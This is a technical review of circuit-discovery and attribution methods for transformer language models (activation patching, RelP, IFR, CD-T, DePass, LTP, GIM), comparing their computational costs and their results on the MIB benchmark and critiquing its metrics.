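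In response to the problems he sees with counterfactuals, Mueller recommends using more of them. He suggests switching components on where they are normally inactive, as well as switching them off, and using more varied data. He concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true overdetermination, with several causes acting at once, in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one leaves a measurable change.

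Edin and colleagues have since described something close to an example, in which attention scores within a single head compensate for one another. They compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad, where each soldier seems not to have caused the death because the other's shot would have been fatal anyway.

A more practical argument for contribution scores is that many predictions have no natural contrast. A sentence from the web doesn't come paired with another that differs in a single relevant respect, and Ferrando and Voita say that patching can't be used for general analysis of such text.

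Rushing and Nanda's study is a counterexample to that claim. They ablated heads one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing each head's activations with ones from unrelated text. Without a matched prompt, a researcher using random replacements can learn that a head matters at a given token, but can't separate its role in choosing "Mary" over "John" from its role in recognizing that a name comes next. The researcher can target that choice without a second prompt by measuring the head's contribution to the logit difference between the two names.

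### Baselines and frozen parts

In one case the two quantities are identical. McGrath and colleagues show that a layer's direct logit attribution equals its direct effect under zero ablation if the final normalization's divisor is held fixed. A researcher who sets the layer's output to zero, keeps every other component at its original value and doesn't recompute the divisor will measure exactly the layer's contribution.

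This suggests that the methods are better sorted by what they compare the component with and how they treat the rest of the model than by whether they intervene.

| Method | What the component is compared with | Treatment of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Zero | Other components and the final divisor stay fixed |
| CD-T | Mean over reference prompts | Decomposition rules split each later step |
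| RelP | Counterfactual prompt | Divisors and activation ratios stay fixed |
| Path patching | Usually a counterfactual prompt | Components off the chosen path stay fixed |
| Activation patching | Counterfactual prompt, mean or zero | Everything downstream recomputes |

CD-T and RelP therefore fall between the two definitions. A head that writes exactly its mean has no relevant part in CD-T, and a head that writes the same output on both prompts has a RelP score of zero. So neither method would select a constant component that IFR always keeps.

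RelP's scores can differ from the effects of removing components when those components are redundant or interdependent. If a and b both equal 1, RelP freezes the ratio of output to input for min(1, a + b) at ½ and gives each component ½, although removing either changes nothing. For a · b, the half rule also gives each component ½, although removing either changes the output by 1. Attribution patching gives the exact removal effects, 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Yet in tests on real models, RelP nearly always agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did. Perfectly redundant or perfectly interdependent components were presumably rare in those tests, and errors from normalization and curved activation functions mattered more.

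Patching can also be made more like decomposition. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization divisor while replacing a head, to limit the side effects of ablation. LRP also freezes the divisor in its backward pass. In the invented model, freezing the divisor would change the effect of deleting head A from 0.57 to 1.0, which equals the head's contribution.

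## What each method costs to run

The forward pass, one ordinary run of the model on one prompt, is a convenient unit of compute. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic if it computes gradients only for the activations, which are the only gradients used in attribution. The Mary-and-John prompt has 15 tokens, including a beginning-of-text token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads to score, or 144 × 15 = 2,160 if each head is scored separately at every position. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, or 15,360 when scored by position.

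### Passes per prompt

In the table, F is a forward pass and B a backward pass.

| Method | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | GPT-2 small, 2,160 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 heads | Llama 3.1 8B, 15,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 146 F | 2,162 F | 1,026 F | 15,362 F |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 F, 1 B | 2 F, 1 B | 2 F, 1 B | 2 F, 1 B |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 12 F, 10 B | 12 F, 10 B | 12 F, 10 B | 12 F, 10 B |
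| LRP, LTP | 1 F, 1 B | 1 F, 1 B | 1 F, 1 B | 1 F, 1 B |
| IFR | 1 F | 1 F | 1 F | 1 F |
| CD-T, first round only | 144 decomposed F | 2,160 decomposed F | 1,024 decomposed F | 15,360 decomposed F |
| DePass | 12 F with 13 slots | 12 F with 181 slots | 32 F with 33 slots | 32 F with 481 slots |

Activation patching needs one run per head, plus one on the original prompt and one on the counterfactual. The backward methods need the same number of passes regardless of the number of heads, because a single backward pass computes a gradient or coefficient for every head and position. Integrated gradients repeat the forward and backward pass at each step. The table uses ten steps, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did.

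IFR needs only one forward pass, but it then has to measure a vector for every head and every pair of positions where one can attend to the other. A 15-token prompt has 120 such pairs, counting each position paired with itself, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads produce 17,280 vectors with 768 entries each. Measuring these roughly 13 million numbers adds only about 1% to the arithmetic of the forward pass. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 1,000 tokens the vectors have 55 billion entries, and measuring them all would take work comparable to the forward pass. The search can avoid some of this work by skipping states that aren't on the route.

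CD-T needs a separate decomposition for every source head, and Hsu and colleagues estimate that each one takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Both the relevant and the irrelevant part have to go through each layer, but the decomposition can start at the source, which on average is halfway up the model. Each further round adds more decompositions. Suppose that in GPT-2 small, the latest head picked is in layer 11 (the last, counting from zero) in the first round and in layer 8 in the second. Three rounds then take 144 + 132 + 96 = 372 decompositions, or 5,580 with heads split by position. The first round alone takes about as much compute as patching every head, so CD-T doesn't need fewer passes than plain activation patching.

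CD-T's advantage is over ACDC, which has to test edges one after another because each result depends on which edges it has already removed. The runs in activation patching are independent and can share a batch. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, although ACDC can skip those into a node that has already lost all its outgoing edges. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges counted the same way, and testing them all would take 44 hours even at a tenth of a second each. Edge attribution patching would still need only three passes per prompt pair.

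Patching whole heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs, which finish in seconds, so a faster method saves little time. The savings are much larger for neurons. Hong and colleagues took 321 seconds to ablate all 11,008 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 2 7B, or about 0.03 seconds per neuron. At that speed, patching each of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take nearly four hours for one prompt, and more than two days if each neuron were patched separately at each token position. RelP would again take three passes.

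### Memory

Methods that need few passes often need more memory. Activation patching only has to store the replacement activations, while a backward pass needs activations from every layer. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this makes LTP demanding on very long prompts.

The memory needed for attention weights grows fastest with prompt length, because each head has one weight for every pair of positions. If stored as full square tables of 16-bit numbers, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads take about 2 GB for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 200 GB for one of 10,000. Modern attention software avoids storing these weights, but IFR, DePass and LTP use them individually, so these methods must either store them or recompute them layer by layer.

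CD-T keeps two parts of each activation, and Hsu and colleagues estimate that one decomposition uses less than three times the memory of a forward pass. DePass is much more demanding because its state has

tokens × slots × width

entries. For the 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer, that is 15 × 13 × 768, or about 150,000 numbers, which is trivial. For the 14,336 neurons of a Llama 3.1 8B layer, it is about 880 million, or 1.8 GB at 16 bits. The MLP rule also needs a share for every combination of token, slot and neuron, which takes another 6.2 GB in each later layer if the software computes all the shares at once. A prompt of 150 tokens would need ten times as much of both.

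Hong and colleagues say that DePass has "minimal memory overhead", but they also acknowledge that memory limits force them to process components in groups, one after another, so their "single decomposed forward pass" becomes several. The claim of minimal overhead is fair when a short prompt is split by token, but splitting by neuron requires processing in groups.

### Why the published runtimes disagree

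Ferrando and Voita report that IFR took 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. They took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues instead of measuring it themselves, so the two times may come from different hardware. The outputs also differ, since IFR produces a graph for each prompt and ACDC produces one circuit for the whole set.

IFR is about 100 times faster than ACDC, a much smaller gap than the difference in their number of forward passes. If ACDC tested all 32,000 edges in 8 minutes, each test took 15 milliseconds for the whole batch of 50 prompts. IFR's single forward pass should take about as long, so nearly all of its 5 seconds must go to scoring edges, building graphs and software overhead. If ACDC skipped many edges, each test took longer, but the forward pass would still be a small part of IFR's time.

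Hsu and colleagues say that ACDC "often takes hours" to find a circuit. Even two hours would be 15 times as long as the 8 minutes that Ferrando and Voita quote. Several obvious explanations don't work:

- Hardware is unlikely to be the cause, because Hsu and colleagues used an A100, a fast data-centre GPU.
- They had fewer prompts for IOI, 25 instead of 50. The other two tasks had 100 each, which could at most double the time.
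- They tried a range of thresholds, but the reported time is the average for one run, not the total. A low threshold does keep more of the graph and leave more edges to test, so this could explain part of the gap.

Hsu and colleagues say that they ran ACDC on nodes, to match CD-T, which makes the gap even harder to explain. At 15 milliseconds each, testing 144 heads would take about 2 seconds. The hours ACDC took suggest that the software still searched over edges and converted the result into nodes afterwards, although their description doesn't confirm this. If so, "from hours to seconds" compares a search over tens of thousands of edges with a search over 144 heads. The other likely cause is a slow implementation.

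Hsu and colleagues say CD-T can find circuits of heads at specific positions, but they measured its runtime on whole heads. By their analysis, runtime is proportional to the number of nodes, so a search that takes 10 seconds over whole heads would take about two and a half minutes over heads at each position of a 15-token prompt. They left positions out of the comparison because ACDC would have taken too long and the edge attribution patching software didn't support them. The edge attribution patching method could support them, since a gradient exists at every position.

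Edge attribution patching took about as long as CD-T in this comparison, even though it needs only three passes per prompt pair and CD-T needs hundreds. On a model as small as GPT-2, fixed overheads can hide even a large difference in passes.

Published times for DePass conflict as well. Hong and colleagues compared it with ablating neurons in one MLP layer:

| Model | Ablation | DePass | Speedup |
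|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 321.0 s | 7.2 s | 44× |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 234.8 s | 2.9 s | 81× |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 134.8 s | 2.2 s | 60× |

Jantsch and colleagues found almost no speedup on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Short factual prompts | Reading-comprehension passages |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 s | 5,371 s |
| DePass | 14.9 s | 5,452 s |
| LTP | 5.0 s | 129 s |

These times probably cover input tokens. Patching all 1,024 heads on even 100 prompts would take more than 100,000 model runs, which can't be done in 15 seconds.

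Batching is the most likely reason for the conflict. Each slot in DePass has to pass through nearly the same matrices as a patched run, so splitting a state into 1,000 slots takes about as much arithmetic as 1,000 patched runs. Hong and colleagues' ablation times look like one run per neuron, whereas DePass can process many neurons together and so uses the GPU more efficiently. Jantsch and colleagues gave every method the same batch size, and the advantage disappeared. (They also used different GPUs and scored different units, so this comparison isn't conclusive.)

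The same table shows that LTP is 3 times as fast as patching on short prompts and 42 times as fast on long ones. The gap grows because patching needs one run per token and each run also takes longer on a longer prompt, while LTP's number of passes stays the same.

Jantsch and colleagues describe LTP's peak memory as comparable to that of the other methods. On the long passages, LTP peaked at 17,512 MB and patching at 15,649 MB, but the model's weights take up about 15,300 MB of that at 16 bits. Excluding the weights, patching used roughly 300 MB, DePass 1,900 MB and LTP 2,200 MB. LTP needed about seven times as much working memory as patching, which could matter on a GPU that barely fits the model.

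### Costs outside the timings

These runtimes exclude the work that comes before the search. Conmy and colleagues divide circuit analysis into three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and metric, choosing the units of the graph, and searching for the circuit. ACDC automates only the search. Researchers often repeat all three steps with a slightly different dataset or graph until they are satisfied, and writing a new set of matched prompts can take longer than an 8-minute search.

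IFR usually avoids this work, but RelP still needs matched pairs, and CD-T needs a reference set. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the need for pairs and their reliance on single-token answers as limitations.

Decomposition also requires rules for handling a model's operations, and these take work to set up. Activation patching only requires a way to overwrite activations, which works on almost any architecture. RelP needs a suitable rule for each kind of operation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them adds work for each model. Hong and colleagues, who tested DePass only on Llama and Qwen models, say that extending it to a new model family mainly means adapting its normalization code and module names. A wrong rule is easy to miss because it still produces plausible scores.

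Changing the threshold takes more recomputation with some methods than with others. With RelP or activation patching, a researcher can calculate the scores once and cut the ranking at any size. IFR can reuse its edge scores and repeat only the search. ACDC has to start again for each new threshold, and CD-T has to repeat every round after the first, because a different choice of heads changes the next targets. Hsu and colleagues varied the threshold between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Anyone who needs to tune it has to run the whole sweep, but the published figure is the average for one run.

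When CD-T's circuits need greedy pruning, the pruning adds runs because it ablates each candidate head in turn and repeats the sweep until a sweep removes no heads. With 20 candidate heads, the first sweep takes 20 runs per prompt. If each sweep removes only one head, the total could reach 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs per prompt, which is more than patching all 144 heads once.

Researchers still have to test every method's circuit by ablation. Suppose a researcher uses RelP on 100 prompt pairs, which takes 300 passes, and then measures faithfulness at 20 circuit sizes on another 100 prompts. Including runs of the full model and the fully ablated model, the test takes 2,200 forward passes, about seven times as many as the search. Adding heads one at a time, as Hsu and colleagues did to compare CD-T with edge attribution patching, takes up to 144 ablated runs per prompt in GPT-2 small, about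 as many as exact patching would have needed to score every head. With testing included, a fast method therefore saves little compute for whole heads in a small model, but it saves a great deal for neurons in a large model, because the number of test runs depends on how many circuits the researcher compares, not on how many components the model has.

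## Agreement with patching on shared benchmarks

Researchers have judged decomposition methods by how well their scores correlate with patching scores, how much their circuits overlap with those found by hand, and how faithful the circuits are under ablation. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What each yardstick can show

Correlation compares a method's scores with patching's scores component by component, as in the tests of RelP and LTP. A high correlation means that the method can replace patching components one at a time, using less compute. It can't show that a method improves on patching, because every disagreement counts as an error. For example, if either of two heads is enough for the right answer, patching them one at a time gives both low scores. High RelP scores for these heads would then lower the correlation, even though a circuit that leaves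 out both heads will fail.

CD-T averaged 97 percent on overlap with manual circuits, which tests whether a method finds components whose roles are already known. This test works only for the few tasks that someone has analysed by hand. Researchers built most of those manual circuits with path patching, so the test isn't independent of patching.

Faithfulness is the only one of the three measures that tests the chosen components together, and it needs no reference circuit. But it is also a patching experiment, since it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from elsewhere. Correlation and faithfulness therefore both rely on patching's definition of importance, so a method that measures contributions instead can score badly on both.

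### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB so that different methods would face the same prompts, counterfactual inputs and metrics. Its circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI, where the counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name.
- Arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The counterfactual prompt has different numbers.
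- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The counterfactual prompt changes the order or the letters of the options.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a hard version, with the same kinds of counterfactual.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results cover 11 pairs of task and model. They exclude GPT-2 small on the colour questions because it gets only 6 percent of them right, and a circuit for a task that the model can't do would mean little.

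Many papers report the faithfulness of a circuit at one size, which depends on where the researcher cuts the ranking. MIB instead measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and summarizes the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that match the full model, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR, so that harmful edges come last, and by absolute score for CMD, so that strong edges of either sign come first.

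Suppose three heads contribute −4, 3 and 3 to a logit difference of 2, and ablating a head removes exactly its contribution.

| Heads kept | Faithfulness, signed ranking | Faithfulness, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | −4 / 2 = −2 |
| 2 | 6 / 2 = 3 | −1 / 2 = −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

Weighting the three sizes equally gives a CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 1.5. The scores behind both rankings are exactly right, yet the circuits in the middle column greatly outperform the model on the task, and those in the last column are far from matching the model. A perfect copy of the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a high CPR is not evidence that a circuit explains the model's behaviour.

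The ten circuit sizes do not count equally, because the benchmark joins their faithfulness values with straight lines and takes the area underneath, which gives the most weight to the largest sizes. The circuits with 20 and 50 percent of the edges have 60 percent of the weight, and the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition, has another 25 percent. All the circuits with 1 percent of the edges or fewer have about 1.4 percent combined. ACDC's greater-than circuit, with 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, would be in that last group. MIB's scores therefore mostly measure how well a method orders thousands of edges, and give very little evidence about circuits small enough for a person to read.

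The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. A ranking that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to the random baselines' averages of 0.27 and 0.72.

Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to solve IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance, so the correct answer was known. They scored each method's ranking of the edges by ROC AUC, the measure that Hsu and colleagues used for CD-T. This test doesn't rely on a manual analysis, but its reference circuit still isn't neutral between contributions and effects, because patching helped to define it. The training procedure swaps activations between prompts and penalizes the model when it doesn't respond as the intended circuit would.

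### How information flow routes score

IFR is the only decomposition method in the original results. The table compares its CMD with those of random circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP with integrated gradients over interpolated inputs (EAP-IG), and uniform gradient sampling (UGS). UGS uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the edges, optimizing for as few edges and as little change in the model's output as possible. It ran out of memory on the larger models.

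| Task and model | Random | IFR | EAP | EAP-IG | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
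| Colours, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| ARC hard, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

Mueller and colleagues describe IFR as significantly better than random in most cases. That is generous. It is worse than random in three of the 11 rows and only 0.02 or 0.03 better in two more. Its average CPR is 0.40, compared with 0.93 for EAP and 1.56 for EAP-IG. For IOI in Llama 3.1 its CPR is 0.09, so some of its circuits do worse than ablating the entire model. (That figure and the CMD of 0.83 can't both be right for the same circuits, because a number and its distance from 1 always add up to at least 1. On a second, private test set the two scores are 0.11 and 0.89.)

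Some of this happens because IFR relies on local similarity, which doesn't depend on the answer or the counterfactual prompt. Constant components fill part of its circuits even though counterfactual ablation doesn't change them, while a small vector that carries the repeated name can score near zero. IFR's scores are also never negative, so it can't rank harmful edges last.

The benchmark also had to adapt IFR, which probably hurts the method's performance somewhat. In MIB's graph, heads are nodes instead of edges, so IFR has to compare each sender's output with each receiver's whole input.

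All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover gets the same score as an edge from that S-inhibition head to any other head in the name mover's layer. EAP can give these edges different scores because it multiplies by the gradient at the receiver.

Another problem is that IFR's scores add up to one at every receiver, so they are not comparable across receivers. In GPT-2 small, 157 components feed the final logits, so their average share is 0.6 percent. A head in the first layer receives only the embedding, which gets a share of 100 percent even if the head does nothing useful. Mueller and colleagues therefore couldn't just keep the top-scoring edges, and instead built IFR's circuits by greedy search from the logits, adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. But once an early head is in the circuit, the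 search still adds its few incoming edges before more useful edges elsewhere.

IFR does best on arithmetic. Perhaps late MLPs do much of the work there, as they do on greater-than, and IFR favours MLPs.

On the small model with the known circuit, IFR scores 0.71, the same as EAP-IG, which has the best overall results on the 11 ordinary pairs. EAP scores 0.73, UGS scores 0.74, and the version of integrated gradients that interpolates internal activations scores highest, at 0.81. So IFR seems about as good as the gradient methods at locating the edges of this circuit, even though its circuits for real models perform much worse.

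But I wouldn't put too much weight on that test. It uses one small model, and the random baseline averaged 0.44 over three seeds when it should be 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

### Exact patching is not the ceiling

Patching every edge exactly does not always give the best circuits, as it should if patching defined importance perfectly. Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching on only three of the 11 pairs. It had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but it scored 0.49 for IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. On the known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28, well below random.

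They suggest that the long runtime is partly responsible, because it forced them to use fewer prompts. They also point out that measuring each edge separately may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The score of 0.28 is far enough below one half that it might also come from a reversed sign, since reversing the ranking would have given 0.72. Whatever the cause, these results are a reason for caution about judging methods by their correlation with single-edge patching, because a method could agree with it perfectly and still produce a poor circuit. A leave-one-out study by You and colleagues found a similar result for input tokens.

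### Two methods that claim the lead

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on MIB, and Edin and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for GIM. They base these claims on different metrics and partly different models.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP only on Llama 3.1 and reported only CMD. They replaced the gradient in EAP and in EAP-IG with RelP's coefficients and averaged the results over three random seeds. For the other methods, they copied the scores from the original benchmark. Edin and colleagues report GIM's CMD on the same model in their appendix, so the two methods can at least be compared on that metric.

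| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Colours | ARC easy | ARC hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.080 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.084 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| GIM | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.110 |

RelP has the lowest score on three tasks, though it is tied on two of them. On average it is level with plain EAP, which uses the ordinary gradient. RelP clearly beats IFR, whose average is 0.59, but so does every other method in the table. The result supports the weaker claim that RelP matches the best gradient methods on Llama 3.1.

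Arora and colleagues report results for the best-performing RelP variant but don't say which variant it was, so it is unclear whether they froze the attention weights, as they did for their neuron circuits. This would matter on IOI because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, and attribution misses that effect when the attention weights are frozen.

The claim for GIM rests on its CPR scores, measured on the public test set with all four models. GIM averages 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG. It scores highest among the edge-based methods in ten of the 11 model-task pairs. The exception is IOI in GPT-2 small, where exact patching scores 2.30 and GIM 2.24. Edin and colleagues' comparison leaves out the benchmark's node-based methods, one of which scored 1.87 on colour questions in Llama 3.1, where GIM scored 1.65. With those methods included, GIM still leads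 in nine pairs, a strong result for a method that needs no more passes than EAP.

However, GIM does not lead on CMD. It averages 0.074 over the 11 pairs, compared with 0.075 for EAP and 0.068 for EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better than other methods at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which improves CPR but not CMD, because CMD's ranking ignores signs.

They also object to CMD itself, arguing that it penalizes methods for correctly detecting negative components. The example with contributions of −4, 3 and 3 supports this. A method that scored all three heads correctly would have a CMD of 1.5, while one that missed the −4 and ranked it last would have 0.83. But the best methods have a CMD of 0.05 or less on most of the benchmark, so the problem can't be severe there.

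CPR has the opposite fault. GIM's CPR of 3.54 for IOI in Gemma-2 means that its circuits, excluding the full model, have an average faithfulness of about 4.4. These circuits are useful for finding what promotes the right answer, but they don't reproduce Gemma-2's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues' table doesn't include GIM, and Edin and colleagues' doesn't include RelP. The CMD figures above slightly favour RelP, but they come from separate experiments, and there is no CPR figure for RelP. Because both methods freeze the normalization divisor and halve gated MLPs, running GIM and a version of RelP with attention frozen on the same edges would help show how much the queries and keys add.

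The closest to a direct comparison with LRP is Edin and colleagues' token-deletion test, which also compared GIM with AttnLRP on six datasets and five Llama and Qwen models. GIM had the larger average drop in output in 17 of the 30 dataset-model pairs, AttnLRP had the larger drop in nine, and the two tied in four.

### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and none used IFR, RelP, GIM or CD-T. Their approaches were:

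- **Combining scores.** One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP. It also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for learning a mask, and a hybrid method averaged all four sets of scores.
- **Choosing edges more carefully.** Another team kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they become a circuit. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose sign wasn't consistent. It then fixed the proportion of positive edges and chose the circuit by integer programming, an exact optimization method, instead of greedy search.
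- **Scoring whole paths.** The third team removed the effect of one complete path at a time, from the input embeddings to the logits.

The hybrid method had the highest CPR on the three pairs it was tested on, including 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Careful edge selection gave good CMD scores on most pairs, such as 0.01 for IOI in Qwen-2.5, but it scored 0.45 on colour questions in Llama 3.1, where ordinary EAP-IG scored 0.14. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

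Even that comparison is less direct than it appears. Arad and colleagues say their results come from the private test set, but their scores for the older methods match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set.

The edge-selection approach should transfer to decomposition methods, because RelP and GIM also produce signed edge scores from which to build a circuit.

### Where CD-T stands

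The original benchmark, the shared task, and the tests of RelP and GIM don't include a score for CD-T, so the published comparisons on MIB don't show whether it finds better or worse circuits than EAP-IG. The same is true of AttnLRP as a method for finding circuits, and of LTP and DePass.

CD-T would probably start at a disadvantage on MIB because it scores nodes, and MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of these, or 1.3 percent of the graph, while the smallest circuit can include only 32. Attribution patching has the same problem when it scores nodes. Mueller and colleagues split each node into the coordinates of its output so that the smallest circuits wouldn't be empty, but attribution patching's CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was still 0.38, against 0.03 for the edge version. A fair test of CD-T would compare it with other node methods.

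CD-T also splits a head's output around its mean, while the benchmark ablates with counterfactual activations. The results for EAP show the effect of such a mismatch.

### Changing the ablation

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with replacement activations from the counterfactual prompt, with mean activations, and with an "optimal" constant trained to damage the model's predictions as little as possible. They then tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with the optimal constant. Over all 11 pairs, switching from counterfactual activations to the mean raised EAP's average CMD from 0.075 to 0.19.

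Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the counterfactual version searches under the same conditions as the test. The order reverses on the known circuit, where the mean scores 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and counterfactual activations 0.73. The gaps are small, but they suggest that some of the advantage of counterfactual methods comes from matching the test rather than from locating the mechanism better.

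This explains only part of IFR's poor results. Its average CMD of 0.61 is far above the 0.19 that EAP gets with mean ablation, which is also mismatched.

The rankings of methods don't always depend on the type of ablation. When Arora and colleagues repeated their subject-verb tests without counterfactual prompts and used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, RelP still outperformed integrated gradients.

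### Changing the prompts

On most tasks, scores change little between the public test set and the new prompts in the private one. But on hard ARC questions in Llama 3.1, EAP-IG's CPR fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, and EAP's fell from 0.82 to 0.26, which is about the level of random circuits. IFR's rose from 0.24 to 0.47, the highest private-set score of any method on this task. Each set has 586 questions, so sampling noise alone seems unlikely to explain these changes, but the cause is unclear. GIM's score of 1.65 on this task is for the public set only.

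CMD scores can also change. EAP's rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on easy ARC questions in Llama 3.1, a larger change than the differences between RelP, GIM and EAP on that task. The colour task has only 50 test questions in each set, and the tables give no error bars for any method, so a lead of 0.02 there is very weak evidence that one method is better.

The circuit can also depend on the prompts used to find it. The shared-task team that resampled the training prompts found that some edges had a positive EAP-IG score in one sample and a negative score in another. Averaging over more prompts gives a more stable score, but it can hide a real difference if an edge helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For example, ACC++ found different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small depending on the order of the names.

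### When different circuits do the same job

Overlap scores, including the one for MIB's trained model, rest on the assumption that there is one right set of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find copying circuits that had different edges but seemed to carry out the same mechanism, which is evidence against this assumption. A method that found one of those circuits would score poorly against another, even though both work.

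Faithfulness doesn't have this problem, since any circuit that reproduces the behaviour can score well. But this also means that two methods can have similar scores without having found the same mechanism. EAP, EAP-IG, RelP and GIM all have a CMD of 0.01 for IOI in Llama 3.1. Finding out whether they agree on how the model does the task would require comparing their edges and testing what each shared component does, ideally in circuits much smaller than those that determine the benchmark's scores.
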